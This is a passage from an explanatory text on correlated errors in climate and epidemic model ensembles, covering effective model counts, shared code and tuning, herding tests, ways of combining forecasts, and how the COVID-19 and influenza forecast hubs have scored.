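The average of *n* independent models would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the *effective number of models*, which is how many independent models would be worth as much as the correlated ones:

effective number = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

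Twenty models with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9, independent models. As the number of models, *N*, grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of models can be equivalent to more than two independent ones.

| Correlation ρ | 5 models | 20 models | 100 models | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
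| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the errors of five models have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, adding 15 more models of the same kind raises the effective number of independent models only from 1.67 to 1.90. Adding just one model with unrelated errors to the original five raises it to 2.25.

Correlated errors also make the spread too narrow. Error that all the models share moves every result by the same amount, so it does not change the distances between them. On average, the variance among the results is only (1 − ρ)σ². An analyst who treats 20 models with ρ = 0.5 as independent will calculate a margin of error for their average that is 4.6 times too small.

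### Shared errors in climate models

Modelers can estimate ρ by comparing their models with past measurements, since the errors in projections aren't known yet. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) mapped the errors of 24 models from CMIP's third phase for 1979 to 1999, covering 35 quantities such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind. For precipitation from December to February, the correlation between each model's error map and the average of all 24 maps was between 52 and 81 percent.

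Pennell and Reichler then removed this common pattern and measured how similar the remaining errors were. Their two methods gave effective numbers of about 7.5 and 9. When they left the pattern in, one method gave only 3 to 4. The lower figure is more relevant for judging agreement because it accounts for the errors all the models share.

Even 3 to 4 is probably too high for judging an average. The method measures how varied the error maps are, and if every pair of models had the same correlation ρ, its formula would be *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ²]. A result of 3 to 4 then corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5. The error of an average depends on ρ rather than ρ², so averaging 24 such models reduces error only as much as averaging 1.9 independent ones. This conversion is rough because some pairs are much more alike than others.

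After Pennell and Reichler removed the common pattern, nine pairs of models still had significantly correlated errors, and in each pair the models came from the same center or shared code. But leaving out six of these closely related models raised the effective number of models by less than 10 percent, so most of the similarity must have had other causes. They suggest it arose because modelers everywhere use similar resolutions, numerical methods and simplifications.

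The estimate depends heavily on which quantity is examined, ranging from about 3 to 15 even without the common pattern. It also describes errors in the average climate of the recent past, and a model that simulates that average well may not simulate trends well.

### Family trees of code

Climate modelers share code freely. Katzenberger and colleagues mention that three American models, a Canadian one, a British one and a Norwegian one all use the same method of calculating radiation in cloudy skies. A flaw in this method could affect all six.

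In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP. They concentrated on the atmosphere, the source of most uncertainty about future warming, and sorted the models into 14 families. The three largest families supplied about 70 percent of the model configurations in CMIP's sixth phase, up from about half in the third and fifth phases. The largest family descends from an American model whose code is public, and the next largest from a European weather model that many centers on the continent can license. Families with private code stayed small, so a model's share of the ensemble depends partly on how easy it is to copy.

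Shared ancestry among models can change the ensemble's results. The models' average *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, rose by 0.47°C between the fifth and sixth phases. When Kuma and colleagues weighted the models by ancestry, so that each member of a large family counted for less, the increase shrank to 0.06°C. Much of the apparent change may therefore have come from which families contributed the most models. But the weighting also widened the gap between the two phases' estimates of how strongly doubled carbon dioxide disturbs the Earth's energy balance, from 0.11 to 0.19 watts per square meter.

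Models from one family sometimes behave alike, but not always. In the sixth phase, all six models descended from a British model had above-average sensitivity, and all five in a family that began at the University of California, Los Angeles, were below average. But the two largest families, with 17 and 14 models in this analysis, were spread widely around the average. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research group, explains in a summary of the study that each center sets its own parameters even for components it shares with others. The wheat modelers also got very different results from the same model.

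Organizers can also look for related models by comparing results. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by their patterns of temperature and rainfall, and recovered many relationships between models from the same institution or with versions of the same atmosphere model. However, two models can give similar results because both are close to the truth. Kuma and colleagues cite an experiment in which hydrologists generated models with known code and could not reconstruct the full family tree from the output. Organizers therefore have reason to ask each team for its model's history.

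The same problem affects comparisons over time. A 2013 follow-up with the same main title, *Climate model genealogy*, found that most models in CMIP's fifth phase were closely tied to their predecessors. A new generation of models may therefore reproduce an old result because it inherited an error from the earlier models.

### Tuning to the same target

Teams that share no code can still have correlated errors if they adjust their models to the same target, which climate modelers call *tuning*. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) is a candid account of how the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg tuned its model.

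In 2013 the institute's modelers corrected several programming errors and found that their model's climate sensitivity had doubled, from about 3.5°C to about 7°C. As the corrected model warmed, it quickly lost low tropical clouds that reflect sunlight. The previous version had already warmed more than the real Earth during the twentieth century, so the new one was bound to do worse. The modelers decided to aim for a sensitivity of 3°C and discussed rejecting anything above 4°C.

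Measuring sensitivity with the full model takes weeks or months, so the modelers ran only the atmosphere for ten simulated years, once with normal sea temperatures and once with the sea 4°C warmer. This let them estimate the sensitivity overnight from the change in the planet's energy balance. The most effective adjustment was making shallow clouds mix more strongly with the surrounding air. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8°C, and its simulations closely matched the observed warming.

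The models' match to the temperature record is not an independent test, because the modelers had worked toward it. Past warming is real evidence about climate sensitivity, so using the record was legitimate. But if 20 teams tune their models to this record, a reader who treats the 20 successful models as separate confirmations counts the same evidence 20 times.

Tuning can also hide disagreement. Aerosols, tiny particles in the air, have offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases, but nobody knows exactly how much. A model with high sensitivity can match past warming if it has strong aerosol cooling, and one with low sensitivity can match it with weak cooling. Jeffrey Kiehl reported this pattern in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (2007). Such models produce similar past warming but diverge in projections, where greenhouse gases dominate.

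Mauritsen and Roeckner tested how well such compensation works, using a simple model with a sensitivity of 7°C. When they more than doubled the aerosol cooling, the total warming was roughly right, but the simulated climate was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Comparing a model with the whole course of past warming can therefore reveal compensating errors that don't show up in the total.

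It is unclear how many centers tune to past warming. In *The art and science of climate model tuning* (2017), Frédéric Hourdin and colleagues report a survey of 23 centers. Of these, 35 percent said twentieth-century warming was an important target, while 30 percent said they would not consider it at all. Mauritsen and Roeckner doubt that explicit tuning of this kind was common in the past, but they point out that CMIP's third and fifth phases had fewer highly sensitive models than chance variation in model development should produce. Centers may have discarded such models, as the institute in Hamburg did with its 7°C version, but there may have been too few models to tell.

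### Reputation and the accepted answer

Modelers know what answer their colleagues expect. In 1979, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put climate sensitivity near 3°C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC's reports in the 1990s gave the same range, although the models had changed a great deal. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues examined this stability in *Anchoring devices in science for policy* (1998). According to Lahn's *Boundary Objects*, they treat climate sensitivity as a particularly stable "boundary object", a concept that scientists and policymakers share but use differently. A familiar range is convenient for both groups, which is a reason to keep it unless the evidence against it is strong. But the evidence may not have improved enough to narrow the range, so its stability does not prove that anyone adjusted a result to match it.

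Consensus can also affect what readers notice. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argues that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement fixed policymakers' attention on the expected outcomes, when policymakers also needed to understand the more extreme possibilities.

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analyze the incentives behind such behavior in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), which considers forecasters who want to appear well informed. Suppose everyone knows that a typical winter brings 250 hospital admissions, but one team's private data point to 400. If both sources are equally reliable, the team's honest forecast is 325. Readers who assume the team is honest can work out that its data pointed to 400.

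After the winter, readers will judge the team by how close its data came to the actual number. The team expects that number to be about 325, so it would look better informed if readers thought its data had pointed to 325. To give that impression, it reports 288, halfway between 250 and 325.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when readers correctly allow for this temptation, and so stop taking exact forecasts literally, forecasts become vaguer but are no longer biased toward the usual value. In a contest with a single prize, by contrast, forecasters exaggerate whatever is different about their own information, because a forecast close to everyone else's is unlikely to win alone. Concern for reputation can therefore make the spread of forecasts either too narrow or too wide.

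A team that knows the accepted value can still be tempted to shade its results toward it, even when the teams' results are kept secret. Withholding the teams' names from readers, as Shea and colleagues did in the reopening trial, should reduce that temptation.

### Tests for herding

Suppose five influenza teams submit projections, see one another's results and submit again, with no new data in between:

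| | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D | Team E | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First submission | 180 | 240 | 300 | 360 | 420 | 300 | 95 |
| Second submission | 240 | 270 | 300 | 330 | 360 | 300 | 47 |

One sign of herding is that the spread has halved although nobody learned anything new about influenza. Another is that every team outside the middle moved its result halfway to the group average.

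Teams can also move toward the average without influencing one another. If Team E's first result came from a single unusually high run, a second run would probably be lower even if the team had never seen the other projections. The organizer can check this by having some teams, chosen at random, resubmit without seeing the others' results. If their projections converge as much as those of the teams that saw the results, seeing the results was not the cause.

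Another test compares the spread among the teams with their past errors. Suppose that in earlier winters the standard deviation among the teams was also about 95, and that their average typically missed the actual number by 150. If the teams' errors had been independent, the average would have missed by only about 95 / √5, or 42. The formulas for the variance of the average and for the spread give a ρ of about 0.7, so the five teams are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones. This calculation requires results from several winters, and it can't show whether the correlation comes from herding or from shared code or data.

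Teams can also converge because they have learned something. In the reopening trial, the groups converged on 184 days of closure because some had misunderstood the question. A team that has learned something should be able to name the mistake it corrected or the argument that persuaded it. Some of these corrections should move results away from the average.

Sealed first submissions, which the organizer collects before any team sees another's results, make it possible to check later whether discussion made the teams more accurate as a group or only brought their forecasts closer together. Suppose the winter brings 400 admissions and the teams' average forecast was 300 both before and after discussion. The average missed by 100 both times, but the teams' typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, fell from 131 to 109 because their forecasts moved closer together.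 Like the wheat modelers with their common calibration procedure, the teams converged without becoming more accurate as a group. If the average had moved to 350, that would have been some evidence of learning, though an improvement in a single winter could also be luck.

The spread of climate sensitivity among the models has grown, whereas herding would narrow it. According to Kuma and colleagues, the standard deviation rose from 0.73°C in CMIP's fifth phase to 1.06°C in the sixth. Several centers published models with sensitivities far above the accepted value. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite evidence that these high values came from a change across the field in how models represent clouds outside the tropics, which suggests that models can also move away from the accepted value together.

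### Whether agreement confirms a result

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a result becomes more credible when many imperfect models produce it. The biologist Richard Levins defended the idea in *The strategy of model building in population biology* (1966), writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He meant that every model contains false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications produce the same result, it does not depend on any particular simplification.

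In *A critical assessment of Levins's The strategy of model building in population biology* (1993), Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to treating agreement among models as evidence that a result is true. If one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But modelers usually know that all their models are false, and in that case the common result may come from a false assumption the models share. Orzack and Sober also questioned what it means for models to be independent.

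How much agreement among models should raise confidence depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose an official thinks a vaccination campaign has a 50 percent chance of preventing a winter wave, and each of five models answers such questions correctly 70 percent of the time. If all five predict that the campaign will work and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 99 percent. If the five are copies of one model, it rises only to 70 percent. If they share an assumption that would make them predict success whether or not the campaign would work, it stays at 50 percent.

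According to Wendy Parker's *When climate models agree* (2011), agreement among climate models makes a prediction likely only if there is good reason to think that at least one of the models is right about it, or that the models would probably have disagreed if it were false. Parker argued that scientists had not established either condition for the ensembles of the time. The low effective numbers of models that Pennell and Reichler found support this caution.

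Elisabeth Lloyd gave a more favorable answer in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015). Climate models differ in many assumptions, but all include the warming effect of greenhouse gases, and separate observations support many of their parts. Lloyd argues that when such models repeatedly reproduce the warming of the twentieth century, their success supports the claim that greenhouse gases caused it. On this view, agreement among models can confirm an assumption they share, provided there is other evidence for it.

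Parker and Lloyd disagree less than it seems, because Lloyd's argument is mainly about the cause of past warming, while Parker's is about predictions. Tuning weakens Lloyd's argument somewhat, since a model adjusted to match past warming adds little support by matching it. The physical evidence for the greenhouse effect does not depend on that match. It is much better evidence that greenhouse gases warm the planet than it is for choosing between a climate sensitivity of 2.5°C and one of 4°C.

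A different kind of method can be a better check than another similar model. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026) calculates sensitivity from the present average state of the climate rather than from a model's simulated response to warming, and gets a value near 3°C. This avoids some of the errors that climate models may share in simulating that response, but it is not a blind test, because Charney's estimate had been well known for more than four decades.

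## Combining the results, or declining to

A health department that receives several projections has to act on them even if it knows the teams' errors are correlated. It can reduce the results to one number, combine them into one probability forecast, trust some models more than others, or report only the range. It can also skip the combined forecast and look for a policy that does reasonably well whichever model is right.

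### The mean, the median and the range

In the first influenza example, five teams reported 200, 220, 240, 260 and 900 admissions. The mean is 364, far above four of the five results. The median is 240, and would still be 240 if the highest team had reported 9,000, so it is safer if the 900 is a typing error. But if that team was the only one to include nursing homes, a department that relied on the median would miss the result it most needed.

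An equal-weight mean uses every result and requires no judgment about which team is better. Katzenberger and colleagues report that most climate studies use it. They also cite several studies in which adding models reduced the error sharply up to about five models and much less after that. Correlated errors would help produce this pattern.

Reporting only the range, 200 to 900, requires no weights and includes every team's result. But the range does not show which values are likely, and adding another team can widen it but never narrow it. Katzenberger and colleagues therefore recommend using the same number of models for each scenario being compared.

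### Why the mean beats the average member

Each model's error is its distance from the mean of all the models plus the mean's distance from the outcome. If we square these errors and average them over the models, the cross term disappears, because the models' distances from their mean add up to zero. This leaves the same relationship as for the wheat groups' errors:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the models − diversity

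*Diversity* here is the variance among the forecasts. Suppose two models forecast 100 and 200 admissions, and the actual number is 110. The average squared error is (10² + 90²) / 2 = 4,100, and the diversity is 50² = 2,500. The difference, 1,600, is the squared error of the mean forecast, 150, which missed by 40.

The squared error of the models' mean prediction equals their average squared error minus the diversity (variance) of their predictions, so it is never larger than that average and is smaller whenever the models disagree. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, points out that this follows from algebra alone. Finding it in climate models therefore provides no information about how good they are.

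The mean can still be less accurate than the best model. The first model missed by 10, while the mean missed by 40. Averaging makes sense if nobody could have known beforehand which model would do best, but less so when only a few models represent an important process well, because the others then pull the mean away from a correct result.

Organizers also should not add odd models just to increase diversity. A third forecast of 600 would raise the diversity from 2,500 to about 46,700, but it would raise the average squared error by more. The mean would move to 300 and miss by 190.

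### Two ways to average probabilities

Now suppose the same two models forecast bell curves centered on 100 and 200 admissions, each with a standard deviation of 10. *Quantile averaging*, also called the Vincent average, averages the models' values at each quantile. Their 2.5 percent quantiles are about 80 and 180, so the combined one is about 130. The *linear opinion pool* averages the probabilities the models give to each outcome. The first model gives an 84 percent chance of at most 110 admissions and the second gives almost none, so the pool gives 42 percent.

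| | Quantile average | Linear opinion pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 150 | 150 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 51 |
| 95% interval | 130 to 170 | 84 to 216 |
| Chance of at most 110 | 0.003% | 42% |
| Chance of 130 to 170 | 95% | 0.1% |

The pool's variance is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means, or 100 + 2,500. The quantile average leaves out the second term. If 110 people are admitted, only the pool's interval contains the outcome. If 150 are admitted, both intervals contain it, but the pool assigned almost no probability to numbers near 150. An official who sees only "84 to 216" would not know that the pool's distribution has two peaks with a gap between them. The quantile average of two bell curves always has a single peak, as *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates.

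Which method is better depends on why the models disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, explain that quantile averaging treats the models as noisy estimates of one distribution, so the differences between them should cancel. The pool treats them as competing hypotheses, so their disagreement is part of the uncertainty. If immunity lasts in one model and fades in another, a forecast halfway between them may describe an epidemic that is impossible under either model.

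The researchers tested this with simulated outbreaks among 1,000 people. Four models assumed different transmission rates, and in one test two of them also assumed that immunity fades. For total cases over a year, the pool scored better than the quantile average on 84 percent of the simulated outcomes. The quantile average peaked between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, although the likely outcomes were 500 to 1,000 or 1,500 to 2,000.

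Fading immunity hardly affects the number of cases in the worst week, because that week comes during the first wave. Quantile averaging forecast this number better on 54 percent of outcomes, and on 71 percent when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. The simulated outcomes came from the same kinds of models as the forecasts, so the test cannot show how well either method would do in a real epidemic.

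The width of the individual forecasts matters too. If each model's intervals have the right width, the pool's will usually be too wide. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes the pool as generally underconfident. But if the models are overconfident, averaging their quantiles can leave the combined forecast too narrow. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) warns of this and proposes a method between pooling and quantile averaging. In the reopening trial, Shea and colleagues found that individual models tended to capture less than half of the uncertainty in the combined forecast, which is a reason to keep the disagreement between them.

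A single extreme model can make the pool very wide. A *trimmed* pool leaves out the highest and lowest probabilities at each value and averages the rest. Trimming everything except the middle gives the median. When Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with unusually fast transmission, the trimmed pool beat the ordinary one on 69 percent of outcomes for the worst week. But trimming, like the median, can discard an extreme result that is correct.

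### Weights for skill and independence

Climate scientists call equal weighting *model democracy*. According to Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, it assumes that the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and distributed around reality, and that their range represents the actual uncertainty. They argue that, strictly speaking, none of this is true. In their scheme, a model loses weight if it fits observations poorly or closely resembles another model:

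weight = e^(−*D*²/*a*²) / [1 + sum over the other models of e^(−*S*²/*b*²)]

*D* is the model's distance from the observations, and *S* is its distance from each of the other models. The analyst chooses *a* and *b*, which determine how strongly the weights depend on skill and similarity, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose Model B is an exact copy of Model A, while Model C resembles neither and fits the observations less well:

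| | *D*/*a* | Top of the formula | Bottom of the formula | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.78 | 2 | 34% |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.78 | 2 | 34% |
| Model C | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 32% |

Without Model B, Model A would have a weight of 68 percent and Model C would still have 32 percent, so adding a copy of Model A does not change the result. With equal weights, adding the copy would have raised the share of A's answer from one half to two thirds.

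Knutti and colleagues applied the scheme to September sea ice in the Arctic, where the case against equal weights is strong because some models have almost no ice today, while others have more ice in 2100 than satellites observe now. They compared the models with the average ice extent from 1980 to 2013, its trend, and the average and variability of monthly temperatures. Under a medium emissions scenario, the unweighted range for 2100 was too wide to support a conclusion. The weighted models projected a nearly ice-free September, with a range of zero to about 4 million square kilometers.

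To test the scheme, they treated each model in turn as the truth and used the others to predict its future sea ice. The predictions correlated strongly with the ice that model simulated. This shows that present ice helps predict future ice among the models, but the test cannot detect an error that all the models share.

The main objection to weighting for skill is that nobody knows how to convert a good fit to the past into confidence about the future. Katzenberger and colleagues cite evidence that past performance correlates only weakly with the size of the projected change. The choice of *a* also matters a lot. A large value restores model democracy, while a small one puts nearly all the weight on a few models, which is risky if they fit the past by luck. Knutti and colleagues recommend choosing the weights separately for each question, because a model that simulates sea ice poorly may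 simulate rainfall well.

Weighting can also encourage herding. An early scheme gave a model less weight if its result was far from the others' average, even if the model matched the present climate. A team that moved its result toward the average would have gained influence without becoming more accurate.

### The climate models that ran hot

For a long time, weighting models equally did little harm to projections of global temperature. Schmidt and Hausfather, in *Hot models and assessed warming*, note that those models' climate sensitivities ran from about 2 to 4.7°C, close to the range the IPCC had assessed. In CMIP's sixth phase, about 30 percent of the models had a higher sensitivity than any model in the fifth.

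Other evidence did not support such high values. A 2020 review combined measurements of recent warming, evidence about ancient climates and studies of physical processes, and put sensitivity between 2.2 and 4.9°C with 90 percent confidence. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 18 percent of the new models had sensitivities above 5°C. The very sensitive models also reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested had trouble simulating the last ice age.

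The IPCC's 2021 report therefore did not use the raw average for its main temperature projections. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by their agreement with observed warming, then combined this average with a simple climate model set to the best estimate of sensitivity. Depending on the scenario, the resulting *assessed warming* for 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7°C below the raw average.

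The IPCC provided these assessed projections only for global temperature and sea level. Researchers studying local heat waves or rainfall still had to use the models directly, and many kept averaging all of them. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues objected to this in *Climate simulations* (*Nature*, 2022) and proposed keeping only models whose *transient climate response*, the warming when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled, lies between 1.4 and 2.2°C. This discards about 40 percent of the models and closely reproduces the IPCC's global projections. Researchers can also compare all the models at the same level of warming, as Lehner and colleagues did, but must then estimate separately when the world will reach that level.

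The correction is well founded because it relies on evidence from outside the ensemble. But some of that evidence is less independent than it looks, because some developers tuned their models to past warming. Hausfather and colleagues still want to keep the hot models, which are useful for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

### Choosing a policy without averaging

*Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) proposed using several climate models without weighting them. The IPCC has acknowledged that no universal, robust method for weighting models exists, and equal weights have no compelling justification either. Under the proposal, a planner therefore treats every credible model as possibly correct and chooses the policy with the smallest maximum *regret*. Regret is how much more a policy costs than the best policy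 the planner could have chosen knowing the right model. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) restates the case.

Suppose a hospital must decide how many beds to prepare. Each empty bed wastes $1,000 and each missing bed costs $4,000. One model forecasts 100 patients and the other 200:

| Beds prepared | Regret if 100 is right | Regret if 200 is right | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
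| 100 | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 150 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 180 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 200 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The rule selects 180 beds. Preparing for the average forecast of 150 would risk a much larger loss, because the average does not reflect that a missing bed is worse than an empty one. A planner who gave each model a 50 percent chance could also account for this difference, and would choose 200 beds. Minimax regret has the advantage of not requiring those probabilities.

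*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applied the rule to six climate models and seven discount rates from 1 to 7 percent. A *discount rate* is how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. Economists disagree about the right rate partly for ethical reasons, so better data alone cannot settle it. The researchers calculated the best policy for each of the 42 combinations, added a policy of doing nothing, and compared the regret of all 43 policies. The results favored a low discount rate of 2 percent. Under most of the assumptions about costs and damages, the chosen policy kept warming below 2°C. Manski notes that the model was simple and left out other uncertainties, such as how emissions would grow without a climate policy.

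Critics reply that the rule gives extreme models too much influence. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proved that when the decision is a single number and the cost curves are convex (they never bend downward), two extreme scenarios determine the choice. If 19 teams forecast 100 patients and one forecasts 300, a planner following the rule would prepare 260 beds, while one who gave all 20 teams equal probability would prepare 100. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) also objects that the rule does not distinguish likely scenarios from unlikely ones. Zachary adds that the ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available, which is hard to defend.

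Manski answers that the planner should include only credible models. But then somebody has to decide whether the forecast of 300 is credible, and that decision changes the plan by 160 beds. Excluding a model is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the rule does not avoid the problem of weighting. The rule works best when there are only a few models and good reasons to take each of them seriously.

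Minimax regret also assumes that one of the listed models is right. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its planner also considers probability distributions that no model produces, but gives them less influence the further they are from the nearest model. In an application to climate policy, this led to stricter limits on total emissions and less room for temporarily exceeding a temperature target. Part of that result comes from the rule itself, which is designed to be more cautious than planning for the worst of the listed models.

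## How accurate combined forecasts have been: the epidemic hubs

Epidemic forecasts are easy to check, unlike combined climate projections for 2100, because teams submit their forecasts to a central hub in advance and the outcome is known within weeks. By May 2022, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

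### Coverage and the weighted interval score

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the Hub's combined forecasts. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicted about 3,600 new hospital admissions for the week ending October 24, with a 95 percent prediction interval of 2,500 to 5,800. Many outcomes are needed to judge whether such intervals have the right width. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. If only 60 percent of outcomes fall inside a team's 95 percent intervals, the team is overconfident.

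Good coverage alone does not make a forecast useful, because a team can achieve it with very wide intervals. The hubs therefore also use the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which penalizes both width and misses. For an interval that should miss the outcome with probability α, the calculation starts with:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the outcome

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. With *K* intervals, the full score is:

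WIS = [½ × distance from the median to the outcome + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] / (*K* + ½)

Suppose two teams forecast 250 influenza admissions. Team A gives a 50 percent interval of 230 to 270 and a 95 percent interval of 200 to 300. Team B's intervals are 200 to 300 and 100 to 400.

| | WIS if 260 people are admitted | WIS if 380 people are admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Team A (narrow) | 7 | 107 |
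| Team B (wide) | 15 | 71 |

Lower scores are better. With 260 admissions, Team A's score is (5 + 10 + 2.5) / 2.5 = 7, and Team B does worse because its intervals are wider than necessary. With 380 admissions, Team A incurs a large penalty because its intervals are too narrow. Teams get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate or hide their uncertainty.

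The hubs use 11 intervals instead of two. Because scores rise with the number of patients, evaluators usually report a *relative WIS*, which compares a model's score with a simple baseline's. The usual baseline predicts that the latest weekly number will repeat, with an interval based on past weekly changes. A relative WIS of 0.8 means 20 percent less error than the baseline.

### Deaths and cases in the United States

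Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths made one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. They compared 28 models, including the Hub's ensemble and its baseline. The ensemble had the lowest relative WIS, at 0.61. Nine models were no better than the baseline.

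The ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained 90 percent of the outcomes. The median for the 26 models that teams submitted was about 78 percent, and three models' intervals contained only about a third of the outcomes.

The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time. One model from the University of Massachusetts came close to the ensemble, with a relative WIS of 0.63 and coverage of 93 percent. But a health department could not have known in April 2020 that relying on that model alone would work almost as well.

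Forecasts of new cases were much less reliable. Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, analyzed 9.7 million case forecasts submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven models beat the baseline at the state level. As cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the 95 percent intervals contained the reported number less than half the time. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the ensemble's intervals missed the reported number in most places, even one week ahead.

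Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by several weeks, so when cases rise, deaths will probably rise too. Ordinary health data have no similar early signal for cases. But the low coverage was partly avoidable, since one team's entry, a combination of several forecasts, had coverage of at least 90 percent for the nation, the states and the counties.

### Europe and England

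The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub covered 32 countries. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt et al., 2023) evaluated the hub's first year, from March 2021 to March 2022, when 48 models took part. The ensemble beat 83 percent of the individual models' scores for cases and 91 percent for deaths. Relative to a baseline that assumed no change, the ensemble's median weighted interval score was 0.71, compared with 1.04 for the participating models, so the typical model did slightly worse than the baseline.

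The ensemble's advantage for cases shrank quickly at longer forecast horizons. Its relative WIS for cases was 0.62 one week ahead and 0.90 four weeks ahead, while for deaths it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. Sherratt and colleagues left out forecasts made around weeks whose data later changed by more than 5 percent, so the results do not show how well the models forecast from bad data.

Accuracy also depended on the type of average. The organizers first took the mean of the models' quantiles, but a few extreme forecasts made the combined intervals very wide, so they switched to the median in July 2021. In a later comparison over the whole year, the simple mean had 81 percent more error than the baseline when forecasting deaths one week ahead, while the median had 39 percent less. Giving more weight to models with good past scores made little difference to the median.

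Ensembles are not always the most accurate forecasts. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covered ten weeks in late 2020, with an evaluation plan registered beforehand. The ensemble had good coverage but did not clearly beat the single models. The review *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* describes a comparison of West Nile virus forecasts in which the historical average number of cases beat most models and the ensemble.

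In England, government and university modelers combined their projections every week. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the combined projections for November 2021 to December 2022. The teams projected hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths for the next four to six weeks, assuming that only the population's immunity would change. These were therefore scenario projections, but scoring them as forecasts is reasonable because England had almost no legal restrictions during the period.

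The organizers gave every model equal weight. The combined projection had the best coverage overall, although one model had a lower median relative WIS for admissions. The models with the narrowest intervals for admissions had the lowest coverage. For deaths, the combined intervals were too wide, so they contained more outcomes than they should have.

### Influenza

CDC has run FluSight, its influenza forecasting project, since 2013, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. Teams used to forecast doctor visits for flu-like illness and now forecast hospital admissions, which matter more to hospitals. The change left modelers with less history to learn from, because only about seven states had consistent data on influenza admissions before 2020.

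CDC also issues a general outlook before each season, and the one for 2025–26 shows why a scoring rule is useful. It said that the peak for RSV, a respiratory virus, would be within 20 percent of the previous season's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the peak fell from 3.9 hospitalizations per 100,000 people to 3.0. It describes the drop as approximately 20 percent and therefore consistent with the outlook. But the drop was 23 percent, so the outlook narrowly missed. WIS would have measured the size of the miss, so no one would have had to decide whether it counted.

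### Why the models miss turning points together

All these projects had trouble when the trend changed. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the rebound caused by the Alpha variant in March 2021 was hard to predict, although policies were fairly stable at the time.

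Many models extend the current trend, and even detailed ones may lack the process that will reverse it. In a model from Manchester that Manley and colleagues describe, for example, the modeler decides when the transmission rate changes. If admissions are falling and immunity is about to wear off, the model's forecast will probably keep falling for too long, and combining it with forecasts from similar models cannot correct the error.

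Errors could also look larger at a peak simply because more people are ill. Manley and colleagues checked this by scoring the logarithms of the numbers, which roughly measures percentage errors. The combined projection still did worst around peaks and troughs.

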